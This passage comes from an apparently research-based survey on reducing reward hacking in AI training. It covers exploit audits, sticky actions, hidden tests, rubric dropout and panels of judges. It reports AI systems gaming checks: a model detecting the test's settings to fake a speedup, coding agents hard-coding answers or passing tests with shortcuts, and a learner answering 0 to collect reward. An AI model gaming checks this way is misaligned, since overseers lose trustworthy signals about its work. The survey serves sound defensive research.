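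*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) recommends searching a task for exploits again after each repair, because an audit of 1,860 tasks found that a single task often had several different exploits. According to Rajan, this method cut Claude Opus 5's success rate in attacks on the Terminal-Bench benchmark from 69.9% to 12.1%.

Developers of large models also work this way. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an agent that searched the company's training environments for leaked solutions and other loopholes, and found many that the company's cleanup had missed. Xiaomi repeatedly closed the loopholes and reran the agent until the agent found no exploit in any environment. The company kept auditing during training, because a learner that is still changing may find shortcuts that the agent missed.

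### What an audit cannot predict

A flaw that lets a learner earn many rewards does not always do much harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on short Python tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or a larger set (about 105). Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from each starting model and measured how many of the solutions that passed the original tests failed the larger set.

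The audit predicted well where the original tests would reward faulty code, with a rank correlation of 0.80 for the main model. On the tasks it flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded solutions failed the larger set of tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. Yet after 400 steps, the model trained with the original tests scored only 0.20 percentage points lower on new tasks, and the share of wrongly rewarded solutions had not grown. Some of the solutions counted as wrongly rewarded were correct, because the larger set had faults too. Zhang confirmed real errors in about 48% of these solutions.

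According to Zhang, training selected among mistakes the models already made and did not teach them a new trick. On the task with the most lasting errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. Such a mistake, like a wrong entry in an answer key, is of little use on other tasks. An audit should therefore record both how many rewards a pattern earns and how many different problems it works on.

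The timing of exploitation depends on the training settings as well as the starting learner. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) attributes reward hacking to training dynamics as well as badly specified rewards, and the 325 training runs by Deng and colleagues support this. Some of their models cheated more at the start but took longer to reach the point where half their answers were cheats. The order of problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem all changed the timing. This is compatible with the results on exposure, which compare patterns within one run, where these settings are the same for every pattern.

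Deng and colleagues built a simulator to predict the timing of hacking. It tracks how likely correct answers and cheats are on each problem. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to forecast runs of a 4-billion-parameter model on the same set of problems. Its median forecasts were off by 11.3% on average, while estimates from five real runs of each setup were off by 23.5% because runs of the same setup varied a lot. The researchers also used the simulator to help choose four problem orders that delayed hacking by 97% on average compared with four standard orders. Unlike an exposure audit, the simulator requires complete training runs.

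The evidence for exposure itself comes from one learner with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. In the main runs, planted answers made up about a quarter of the preliminary training examples, and a natural habit may develop differently from a planted one. Larger learners may also find patterns that nobody has listed.

Very rare patterns are also hard to find by sampling. If a learner produces a trick once in 100,000 answers, a builder needs about 300,000 samples to see it three times. The research group EleutherAI is working on a way to find such patterns with fewer samples. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on exploitative solutions, has the copy write out its reasoning, and gives the opening of that reasoning to the original model to continue. This makes exploits easier to trigger, but it may not accurately show how often they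 occur naturally. EleutherAI considers it more realistic to watch whether the estimates rise over time.

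## Randomizing what the teacher asks and rewards

An audit finds the flaws that a builder thinks to test for or that appear in a sample of the learner's answers. Randomizing parts of the teacher can also defeat tricks that nobody has identified, because a trick that relies on a regularity fails without it. Shuffling the food items worked this way for the evolved networks. Randomizing helps less when the trick does not depend on the randomized part staying fixed.

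### Memorized moves in Atari games

In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues examined a platform researchers use to compare learners on dozens of games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The platform was fully deterministic. Each game began in the same state, and the same moves always led to the same result, so a learner could score well by memorizing a good sequence of moves.

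A program called the Brute stores the sequences of moves it has tried, replays the best one so far, and occasionally inserts a random move to look for a better one. It doesn't need to interpret the screen, because in a deterministic game the moves made so far determine what the screen shows. In an earlier comparison with a different protocol, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

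Machado and colleagues proposed *sticky actions* as the remedy. At every time step, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the previous move instead of carrying out the new one. The table compares the Brute with DQN, a neural network that chooses its moves from the screen. Both trained for 50 million frames, with and without sticky actions.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
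|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

On Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in the deterministic games but less than a quarter of DQN's score with sticky actions. If every move in a sequence differs from the one before it, ten moves go through unaltered 5.6% of the time (0.75¹⁰) and twenty moves 0.3% of the time. After an altered move, the Brute is usually in a situation for which it has stored nothing useful, while DQN can react to whatever is on the screen.

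A common alternative is to begin each game with a random number of idle steps, up to 30. According to Machado and colleagues, programs like the Brute still do well under this rule because the game is still deterministic once play begins. In Freeway, the idle steps have no effect. *First return, then explore* (2020) notes that with only 30 possible starting states, memorization is harder but still possible. A learner needs 30 sequences instead of one, and if the opening screens differ, it can tell which sequence to play. Sticky actions can change the course of the game at any step, so a run of just twenty moves can be disrupted in about a million different ways.

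The kind of noise matters too. In Q\*bert, one wrong jump off the pyramid loses a life, so replacing moves with random ones would hurt even good players. With sticky actions, a player can choose to do nothing before reaching the edge, and the earlier jump command will probably have lapsed by the time a jump would be fatal. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for such experiments, reports that sticky actions still typically lower the scores of both DQN and a stronger learner called Rainbow, but that Rainbow stays ahead.

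### Passing a random test by chance

Charles Ofria randomized the inputs to his test for fast replication, but his digital organisms kept getting past it by performing the tasks that sped them up only some of the time. Lehman and colleagues explain that an organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and the survivors then replicated faster.

An organism could still get through with one lucky pass. Suppose it performs the task with probability *q*, passes the test with probability 1 − *q*, and afterwards gains an advantage proportional to *q*. Its average gain is proportional to *q*(1 − *q*), which is zero if it always or never performs the task and highest if it does so half the time. If the test required ten passes in a row, an organism that performed the task half the time would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing, but one that performed it 10% of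 the time would still have a 35% chance. Ofria's final solution was to drop the separate test and track replication rates in the real environment.

### Regularities that every draw shares

Randomly generated inputs can still share a property that a learner can exploit. *Omokage* (2026) tests how well AI agents speed up programs for graphics processors. One task was to find the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network. The benchmark drew the length of each link at random between 0 and 256. Each point had about 25 links of length zero, and these connected the whole network, so every shortest distance was zero. Four models exploited this, and their programs ran 24 to 78 times above the benchmark's performance bound.

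Drawing more networks would not have exposed the shortcut, because each point had an average of 25 zero-length links and the chance that a given point had none was roughly 1 in 70 billion. The researchers instead switched to measured delays between computers on the internet, and required that inputs resemble real use and not guarantee that a shortcut wins. When they reran the agents, no solution to this task exceeded the bound.

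*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes a similar case. The task was to speed up a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, but the test generator produced only positive numbers, which the function leaves unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that detected the test's settings and returned the input untouched, for a 374-fold speedup. The program also contained a real version of the function for any other input.

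Raising a simulated customer's sampling temperature has the same limit. It varies the wording, but a model that cooperates in every conversation will still cooperate.

A teacher can also hide a random subset of its tests from the learner. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard problems and withheld a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. On problems with sound tests, no solution with hard-coded answers passed the hidden ones. But in three cases Claude Code used a shortcut that passed both the visible and the hidden tests, because the tests covered the problem poorly. The hidden tests also flagged a few genuine attempts that had each failed only one hidden test. A language model that read the code was better at distinguishing cheating from genuine attempts, and the hidden tests improved detection only minimally.

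This is expected when the hidden tests come from the same source as the visible ones. A shortcut that fails on 1% of such tests will pass ten random ones about 90% of the time, while a program that only stores the visible answers will fail almost at once. *X-Coder* (2026) reports evidence of the second kind of failure. Of 700 attempts by a coding model trained with reinforcement learning, 60 contained an exploit, usually hard-coded sample answers. Of those 60, 59 failed every hidden test, and the other also contained a correct algorithm. Both studies examined finished models, so they show what hidden tests catch but not how a changing set of tests would affect training.

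### Shuffling the order of answers

Answer order is easy to randomize, and studies disagree about how much it matters. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) contains questions with several right options. For Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, shuffling the options lowered the share of exactly correct answers by 24 percentage points. *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) found that shuffling changed accuracy by less than one point on average for models trained with reinforcement learning on medical questions, but those models had little order dependence left to remove.

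*Maya a1* (2026) compared training with and without shuffling the options. It measured how unevenly a model's choices were spread over the option positions, with 0 meaning perfectly even. With three options, the unevenness was 0.092 before training, 0.024 after training without shuffling and 0.002 after training with it. With twelve options, shuffling made almost no difference (0.048 without it and 0.049 with it).

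Shuffling does not prevent tricks that don't depend on order. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) reports that models trained on multiple-choice questions can rule out obviously wrong options without solving the problem, and that they learn patterns tied to the number of options. The study notes that the developers of two large models, Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5, either discarded such questions or turned them into open-ended ones.

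Order can matter much more when a model is the judge. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model that compares pairs of answers was right 75.8% of the time with the answers in their original order and 29.6% with every pair reversed. The researchers randomized the order when collecting rewards for their own training. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that changing the order of items in a rubric prompt changed the top-ranked answer in 21% to 38% of cases, even for the least biased judge.

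Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, measured how the order in which a judge sees images affects training. They trained an image generator with GRPO, using a judge that compared the eight images in each group two at a time. When the judge saw each pair in only one order, the image shown first won 62.5% of the time. Since earlier images always came first, the average reward fell from 0.625 for the first image in a group to 0.376 for the last. The generator cannot learn to exploit this bias, because it cannot choose an image's place in the group, but the bias makes the reward less informative.

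A separate preference model then compared the trained generator's images with the original generator's. The trained generator won on 62.6% of prompts when the judge saw one order and on 63.2% when it saw both orders and voted on each. This difference is negligible, since individual runs typically varied by about five points. Adding the strengths of the judge's two preferences raised the figure to 66.4%.

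Suppose the judge favors image A by 1.5 in log-odds when A comes first, and favors B by 0.5 when B comes first. Counting votes gives a tie. Adding the log-odds gives 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 in favor of A, and any constant bonus for coming first cancels out. Tied votes are common. In one dataset, the judge picked different images in the two orders for 45% of pairs among the top-ranked images.

Balancing the order of the images does not remove other influences on the judge. When Chang and colleagues showed the judge all the images at once, adding one that was clearly worse could change which of the others won, and most of this effect remained after averaging over different orders. Showing only two images at a time nearly eliminated it, but these pairwise comparisons took 56 judgments per group instead of one and raised the time per training step from 43.6 to 81.2 seconds. The experiments did not vary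 the wording of the judge's prompt, so they do not show whether randomly rewording it would help.

### Dropping criteria at random

A rubric gives a learner a fixed target. Many rubrics contain generic criteria, such as "well-organized", so a learner that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can earn the same credit on thousands of prompts. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make such habits less reliable by leaving out a random part of the rubric each time.

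For each prompt and training step, the program drops a random share of the criteria, but always keeps at least three:

reward = weight of kept criteria that the answer meets ÷ weight of all kept criteria

All the answers in a GRPO group share the same selection of criteria. Otherwise one answer might earn points for its diagnosis and another for its layout, and comparing their scores would be meaningless. The judge still grades every criterion in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

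Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers to separate benchmark questions against their full rubrics to give a reference score. Sonnet costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. The table shows results for the largest model. "Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

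| Field and share dropped | Best reference score | Late reference score | Criteria wrongly credited, late | Late training score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, none | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% | 94.8 |
| Science, 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8% | 96.3 |
| Science, 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% | 95.7 |
| Medicine, none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% | 98.0 |
| Medicine, 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9% | 97.8 |
| Medicine, 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% | 97.6 |

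The training scores are nearly the same with and without dropout and do not reflect the damage. In science, the reference score peaked near step 200 in all three runs. By step 600 it had fallen 21.5 points without dropout, 18.0 with 30% dropout and 16.4 with 50%. Dropout reduced the decline but did not prevent it. The difference between no dropout and 50% dropout persisted when Yang and colleagues extended training to two full passes through the data.

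The gains came mostly from criteria that require substance. In science, the reference judge accepted 55.9% of comparison criteria with 50% dropout, up from 41.9%, while its acceptance of criteria requiring examples rose only from 59.5% to 63.4%. Without dropout, late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer reached the length limit.

Dropping too many criteria also did harm. In medicine, dropout rates from 20% to 50% gave higher late reference scores than no dropout, but a rate of 60% gave a score half a point lower than no dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters in an answer. The researchers also tried the opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished the answers in a group. This produced the lowest late score of all the medical runs, 27.0.

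Most of these figures come from single runs, and scores can vary by chance. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 23.2 in medicine without dropout and 26.2 with 50% dropout, but only 23.1 when the researchers repeated the dropout run. Medical gains of one to three points are therefore uncertain. The largest model's gains of 6.4 and 7.0 points in science are more convincing because both dropout rates gave similar results.

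### Why random criteria slow a trick without removing it

Randomization can change which behavior earns the most reward, or only how quickly the learner finds it. If a learner cannot see the random draw before it answers, its expected reward for an answer is the average over all draws. Sticky actions lower that average for memorized sequences, as channel permutation did for memorized codes. Renaming the trains lowers it for an answer that lists the eastbound trains. When Helff and colleagues trained a model without renaming, its rewards on the original and renamed trains began to diverge around step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 of 10 points by step 500.

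Rubric Dropout barely changes an answer's average score. If all criteria have equal weight and the program always drops the same number of them, an answer's average score over all possible selections equals its score on the full rubric. The answer that scores highest on the full rubric therefore also has the highest average score under dropout, even if its score comes from the judge's mistakes.

Dropout can still affect how quickly the learner gets there. Yang and colleagues calculate that, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropping a share *f* of the criteria multiplies every answer's expected advantage by the same factor, 1 − *f*. It also adds noise:

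variance = *f*(1 − *f*) × sum over criteria of (weight × difference from the group's average)²

Suppose two answers are each six points above their group's average and *f* is 0.5. One gets its lead from a single criterion worth six points, so the variance is 0.25 × 36 = 9. The other gets its lead from six criteria worth one point each, so the variance is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. An advantage that depends on one criterion therefore varies much more. Yang and colleagues offer this as motivation for the method, not as a proven mechanism.

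GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the difference larger. Suppose the answers in a group differ on only one criterion, which some of them meet with a stock phrase. Dropout removes that criterion half the time, which makes all the scores equal, so the learner learns nothing from the group. Otherwise, the division restores the advantage to its full size. Training therefore reinforces the stock phrase at half the usual rate. If the better answers meet six criteria that the others miss, independent dropout removes all six in only one of 64 draws on average, so training reinforces the improvement at 98% of the usual rate. Training still reinforces the stock phrase whenever its criterion is kept, which fits the slower but continuing decline in the experiments.

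Near-duplicate criteria make this randomization less effective. If three criteria reward the same habit and the program drops each independently with probability 0.5, it drops all three only 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time, so the habit still earns credit in 87.5% of draws. One medical rubric about an elbow injury in small children had three differently worded criteria for stating the age after which the injury becomes rare.

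Yang and colleagues therefore also tested *Block Dropout*, which groups criteria with similar wording before training and keeps or drops each group as a whole. A habit rewarded by three similar criteria then loses all of that credit half the time. Block Dropout had a higher late reference score than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of field and model size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain comes from the 4-billion-parameter medical model, the only case with two runs of each method, and compares only the later runs. Averaged over both runs, the gain is about 0.9 points. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, although its consistent direction is encouraging.

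Dropping rubric criteria at random cannot make up for a criterion the rubric lacks, such as a penalty for padding or false claims. It also does not correct a judge that credits the same kind of wrong answer every time.

Stopping at the right time can matter more than dropout. In science, the 8-billion-parameter model trained without dropout scored 67.5 at its best checkpoint, about ten points above the best dropout run's average late in training. So a builder who can run a reference judge every 20 steps should use it to choose the checkpoint. Dropout is most useful as a low-overhead safeguard when the builder cannot check that often and may train for too long.

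## Using several different teachers

If a judge always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, varying the rubric will not stop a learner from exploiting it. Adding a second judge that rejects such answers might stop the learner, because a trick that works on only one of several teachers usually earns less reward than it would from that teacher alone.

Using several teachers helps less when they often make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges each accept 10% of wrong answers, and an answer earns a reward only if all three accept it. If their errors are independent, all three accept 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of wrong answers. Now suppose that half of each judge's errors are common to all three. The panel then accepts 5% of wrong answers because of the common errors, plus about 0.01% because other errors happen to coincide. That is half as many as a single judge accepts, instead of a hundredth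 as many. The 5% is only a starting rate, because training moves the learner toward the wrong answers that all three judges accept.

### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers first tested this idea on reward models, which estimate human preferences. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgment. It labeled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained five much smaller reward models on the labels. The five differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. The researchers combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean with a penalty for disagreement:

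combined score = mean − λ × variance

For example, with three models, a trick might score 1.0, 0.3 and 0.2, while an honest answer scores 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4. The trick has the higher mean (0.50 to 0.45), but the honest answer has the higher minimum (0.4 to 0.2) and the higher penalized mean with λ = 0.5 (0.449 to 0.437).

In one test, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and the ensemble picked the best. The reference score of the chosen answers was up to about 30% higher than with a single small reward model, and up to about 75% higher when the researchers had flipped a quarter of the labels. With flipped labels, picking from more and more answers eventually lowered the reference score under the mean, but not under the minimum or the penalized mean. In reinforcement learning, these two methods reduced the decline, but preventing it also required a small penalty for drifting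 from the original model. A single reward model needed a drift penalty 20 times as large, which lowered final performance.

This setup favored ensembles, because the label errors were random. Human preferences can have consistent biases, which every reward model trained on them may learn. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They compared ensembles whose five members shared their initial training on general text with ensembles whose members each went through that training separately. When the reward models chose among candidate summaries, the chosen summaries beat the original model's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared its initial training and 90% with one that didn't. Taking the minimum of the members' scores did worse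 overall than the other ways of combining them, and taking the mean was usually the best or close to it.

Even the more varied ensembles did not stop five habits that all their members rewarded. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in the preference data for a helpful assistant, but about half of the assistant's answers after training with the ensemble. Models trained to write high-quality summaries made them twice as long and copied more from the source, while those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes answers so far from the preference data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. Their scores then agree, so penalizing disagreement does not help. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this result. As an ensemble grows, the trained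 model converges on the one that the members' average reward favors, so any bias they share remains.

Ensembles that use less compute may share even more errors. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one reward model three output layers instead of training three models. This also reduced overoptimization compared with a single reward model, but the three outputs depend on the same internal features.

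### How often language models make the same mistakes

Judges from different companies may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

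Models from the same company were more likely to give the same wrong answer when both were wrong, but so were more accurate models, even from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Company names are therefore a poor guide to how different two judges are.

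Kim and colleagues graded models using another model's answers as the key. Models less accurate than the one supplying the key scored too high, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever it matched a mistake in the key.

A standard formula converts the average correlation ρ between judges' errors into the number of independent judges that a panel of *n* is worth:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

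The three judges that share half their errors have a correlation of about 0.47, so they are equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. Real panels are also equivalent to far fewer independent judges than they contain. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and using different model families or prompt styles did not eliminate the shared errors.

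Adding more judges of the same kind soon stops helping, because the effective number of independent judges cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), an e-commerce labeling project, used 21 combinations of model and prompt with an average correlation of 0.36. They were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, and at that correlation a thousand would be equivalent to less than 2.8. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. The panel still did better than any of its members.

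These figures come from grading answers that nobody had optimized against the panel. During training, a learner moves toward the errors the judges share, so the panel's effective size probably falls further.

### Panels as the training reward

Most work on panels concerns evaluation, but several studies from 2026 use them for training. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics without an answer key. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that a judge would reply "yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. When the learner judged its own answers, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the learner had begun to repeat its final answer and call it the only logical conclusion.

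Averaging the rewards from four different models, including the learner, made the reward smoother but led to the same late collapse. The method averages the logarithms of the probabilities that the judges give to "yes", so a single very low probability counts heavily. If one judge gives "yes" a probability of only 0.1%, that alone lowers the average by 1.7. Even so, the learner found stock phrases that most of the judges accepted.

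A few known answers helped more than the extra judges. When the learner graded its own work and was shown the correct answer while grading 1% of the prompts, training longer reduced accuracy only slightly. So few answers may have been enough because the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the judge says "yes". Suppose a stock phrase raises that probability from 95% to 99%. That adds about 0.04 to the reward on each prompt, or 4.1 over 99 prompts. On the one prompt where the judge sees the correct answer, the probability might drop from 99% to 0.1%, which lowers the reward by 6.9. With a simple pass-or-fail reward, 1% might not be enough.

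Judges on a panel can also wrongly reject the same answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know." An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. With lenient judges, the models learned to answer everything, so Yue and Vance made the judges stricter, until the judges accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. The stricter judges rejected most correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire.

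The training set had 750 questions, and each model initially knew the answers to only twelve of those about former states. A majority vote of five strict judges rejected ten or eleven of those twelve answers. After training, on questions outside the training set, Llama refused to name 95% of the former capitals it had known, and Qwen refused 85%. With single judges, the figures had been 89% to 98% for Llama and 53% to 82% for Qwen, so the panel gave no protection. With the words "I don't know" blocked, models trained by single strict judges still named at least 90% of the capitals they had refused.

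With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the only judge, neither model refused any of these capitals. Part of the difference comes from strictness, because Sonnet ran at its normal threshold. A weaker judge that saw the correct answers also caused no loss at its normal threshold, but it did cause a loss when the researchers made it as strict as the others.

By contrast, when a judge wrongly accepted a single answer, the learner repeated the mistake mostly on that question, and about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. A panel's errors about a whole kind of question or answer therefore matter more than its isolated errors.

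A learner can also supply the votes itself, if the builder collects them before training. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers per question from the untrained model and used the majority answer as the key if at least 20 agreed. On average, training on this key came within 0.2 points out of 100 of training on a real one, but it did worse where the model was overconfident. Counting votes during training is riskier, because the learner can then change the key by changing its own answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for matching the majority of its own current answers. It earned full reward by answering 0 to unrelated science problems, even after working out the right answer.

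### Using disagreement between judges

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) report better results from a panel of two judges. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical prompts, and each judge used a rubric to give every answer one overall rating. If the two ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale, the researchers replaced the answer's reward with the group's average, so the answer had no effect on training. A second method gave each judge a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + variance), where the variance measures how widely the judge's probabilities spread over the possible ratings. A judge certain of a 4 gets a weight of 1, while one split evenly between 1 and 5 has a variance of 4 and gets a weight of 0.2.

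| Training judges | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, disagreements dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, disagreements dropped | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, both methods | 0.364 |

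Plain averaging did worse than using the better judge alone. Combining both methods did best, including when a model from another family graded the answers.

The size of the gain is uncertain. On a sample of 1,000 test questions, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.314 with no answers dropped, 0.273 with 2% dropped, 0.330 with 5% dropped and 0.301 with 9% dropped. Much of this variation may be due to chance differences between training runs, since there is no obvious reason why dropping 2% should hurt and 5% should help. In science, where Liu and colleagues trained five models per method, the best panel scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, which is not a significant difference. They also warn that dropping disagreements can discard cases where only one judge spots a real safety problem.

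### Choosing how to combine verdicts

Requiring every judge to accept an answer blocks the most tricks but also rejects the most right answers. The table extends the three-judge example, assuming that each judge also rejects 10% of right answers and that these errors overlap in the same way.

| Errors | Rule | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Unanimity | 0.1% | 27.1% |
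| Independent | Majority | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Half in common | Unanimity | 5.0% | 19.2% |
| Half in common | Majority | 5.8% | 5.8% |

When three judges share half their errors, requiring all three to approve an answer lets through only slightly fewer wrong answers than a majority vote does, and it rejects more than three times as many right ones. Unanimity still has one advantage in training, because a trick that fools only two of the judges passes a majority vote every time but is rejected when all three must approve.

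If the reward is the mean of three judges' scores, a trick that fools only one judge earns a third of the full reward. GRPO can undo this reduction because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every other answer in the group scores 0, the trick gets the same advantage as if all three judges had accepted it. Averaging therefore protects least on hard problems, where few answers pass without a trick.

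Rotation means picking one judge or prompt at random each time. An answer's expected score equals the mean score across all the judges or prompts, but rotation needs only one call per answer. *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training agents, draws the judge's prompt at random for every call so that a learner cannot fit a single prompt. All the answers in a group should share one draw, as in Rubric Dropout. The results from *SynthAVE* suggest that rotating among model families would help more than rotating among prompts for one model.

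Another option is to query the same judge several times and require every verdict to be positive. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a system called ZeroGUI does this with an agent's screenshots, which greatly reduces false positives. This removes errors that vary between calls, but not wrong answers that the judge accepts every time.

| Method | Calls per answer, three judges | Main weakness |
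|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | Fooling one judge can be enough. |
| Minimum | 3 | The harshest judge sets every score. |
| Mean minus a disagreement penalty | 3 | The penalty needs tuning and misses shared errors. |
| Unanimity | 1 to 3, stopping at the first rejection | It rejects many right answers. |
| Majority | 2 or 3 | A trick that fools two judges always passes. |
| Rotation | 1 | The rewards are noisier, and fooling one judge still pays some of the time. |

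### When one strong judge is better

Several weak judges are worth using only if they make different mistakes. A builder can test this by giving every candidate judge the same set of known wrong answers and counting how many the panel accepts. If a panel of three weak judges accepts 5% and one strong judge accepts 3%, the strong judge is the better choice, and it costs no more as long as its price per call is at most three times that of a weak judge. The builder should repeat the count during training with the learner's own answers, and should also compare the rejected right answers by kind of question, because overall accuracy can hide a kind of question on which right answers are rejected.

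A strong judge also helps when the weak judges all lack the same knowledge, because voting cannot supply it. For matters of taste, a single model trained on human preferences may be enough. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that its 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 88.6 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 86.0 for an ensemble of LLM judges. The ensemble did better on two benchmarks that focus on objective correctness. All of these benchmarks test grading, so they do not show which grader would be harder for a learner to exploit.

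A builder with several strong judges should keep at least one out of training as an independent check, like the panel in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

### Varying the tasks

A learner trained on a limited set of tasks can also memorize them instead of learning a general method. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) measured how many tasks it takes to prevent this. Each task was a hidden rule that multiplied eight inputs by fixed weights and added the results, with a little random noise. A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, saw up to 16 examples of a rule and had to predict the next output.

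The network could use either of two strategies. A memorizer compares the examples with a stored list of training rules. This strategy works best on those rules but fails on new ones. A general learner works out the weights from the examples. The researchers calculated the ideal predictions for each strategy and compared the network's predictions with them.

The total stayed at 128 million training sequences and only the number of rules varied, so any difference came from the diversity of rules and not from more data. With up to about 64 rules, the network behaved like the memorizer. With tens of thousands, it came close to the general method, even on new rules.

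The effect of adding data without adding rules depended on how many rules there were. Below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, more data made the network more like the memorizer. Above the threshold, more data made it better at new rules, although memorizing would still have given a lower training error. The threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 rules for a smaller network, and it roughly doubled when the number of inputs doubled.

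Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (*RLVE*, 2025) found a similar benefit in reinforcement learning with language models. They wrote 400 environments. Each is a program that generates one type of problem, such as sorting numbers or solving Sudoku puzzles, and checks the answers. When a learner gets at least 90% of the hardest current problems right, the program adds harder ones.

To measure the effect of diversity, they trained four models on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, using the same training setup each time. Each larger set contained the smaller ones. Every model did better on 50 other environments when trained on more environments. More data cannot explain this, because a single environment can generate unlimited new problems. But a larger set is more likely to include environments similar to the test ones, so part of the gain may come from overlap in skills.

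In a second comparison, training on all 400 environments raised the average score of an already heavily trained model by 3.37 points on six reasoning benchmarks. Continuing the model's original training raised it by only 0.49 points, with more than three times the computation. But the 400 environments differed from the original training data in content and adaptive difficulty as well as variety, so this result does not isolate the effect of variety.

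Training on many environments should also limit what a learner can gain from a flaw in any one checker. If 256 environments each supply an equal share of the problems, a trick that works in only one can earn rewards on about 0.4% of the problems. A flaw in code that all the environments share, such as the part that extracts the final answer, would still be exploitable in every environment. Zeng and colleagues measured accuracy, not reward hacking, so their results do not directly test this protection. They wrote all 400 environments by hand because language models had trouble producing clear tasks and checkers that could handle varied answers. A builder who generates environments automatically would have to audit each new checker.

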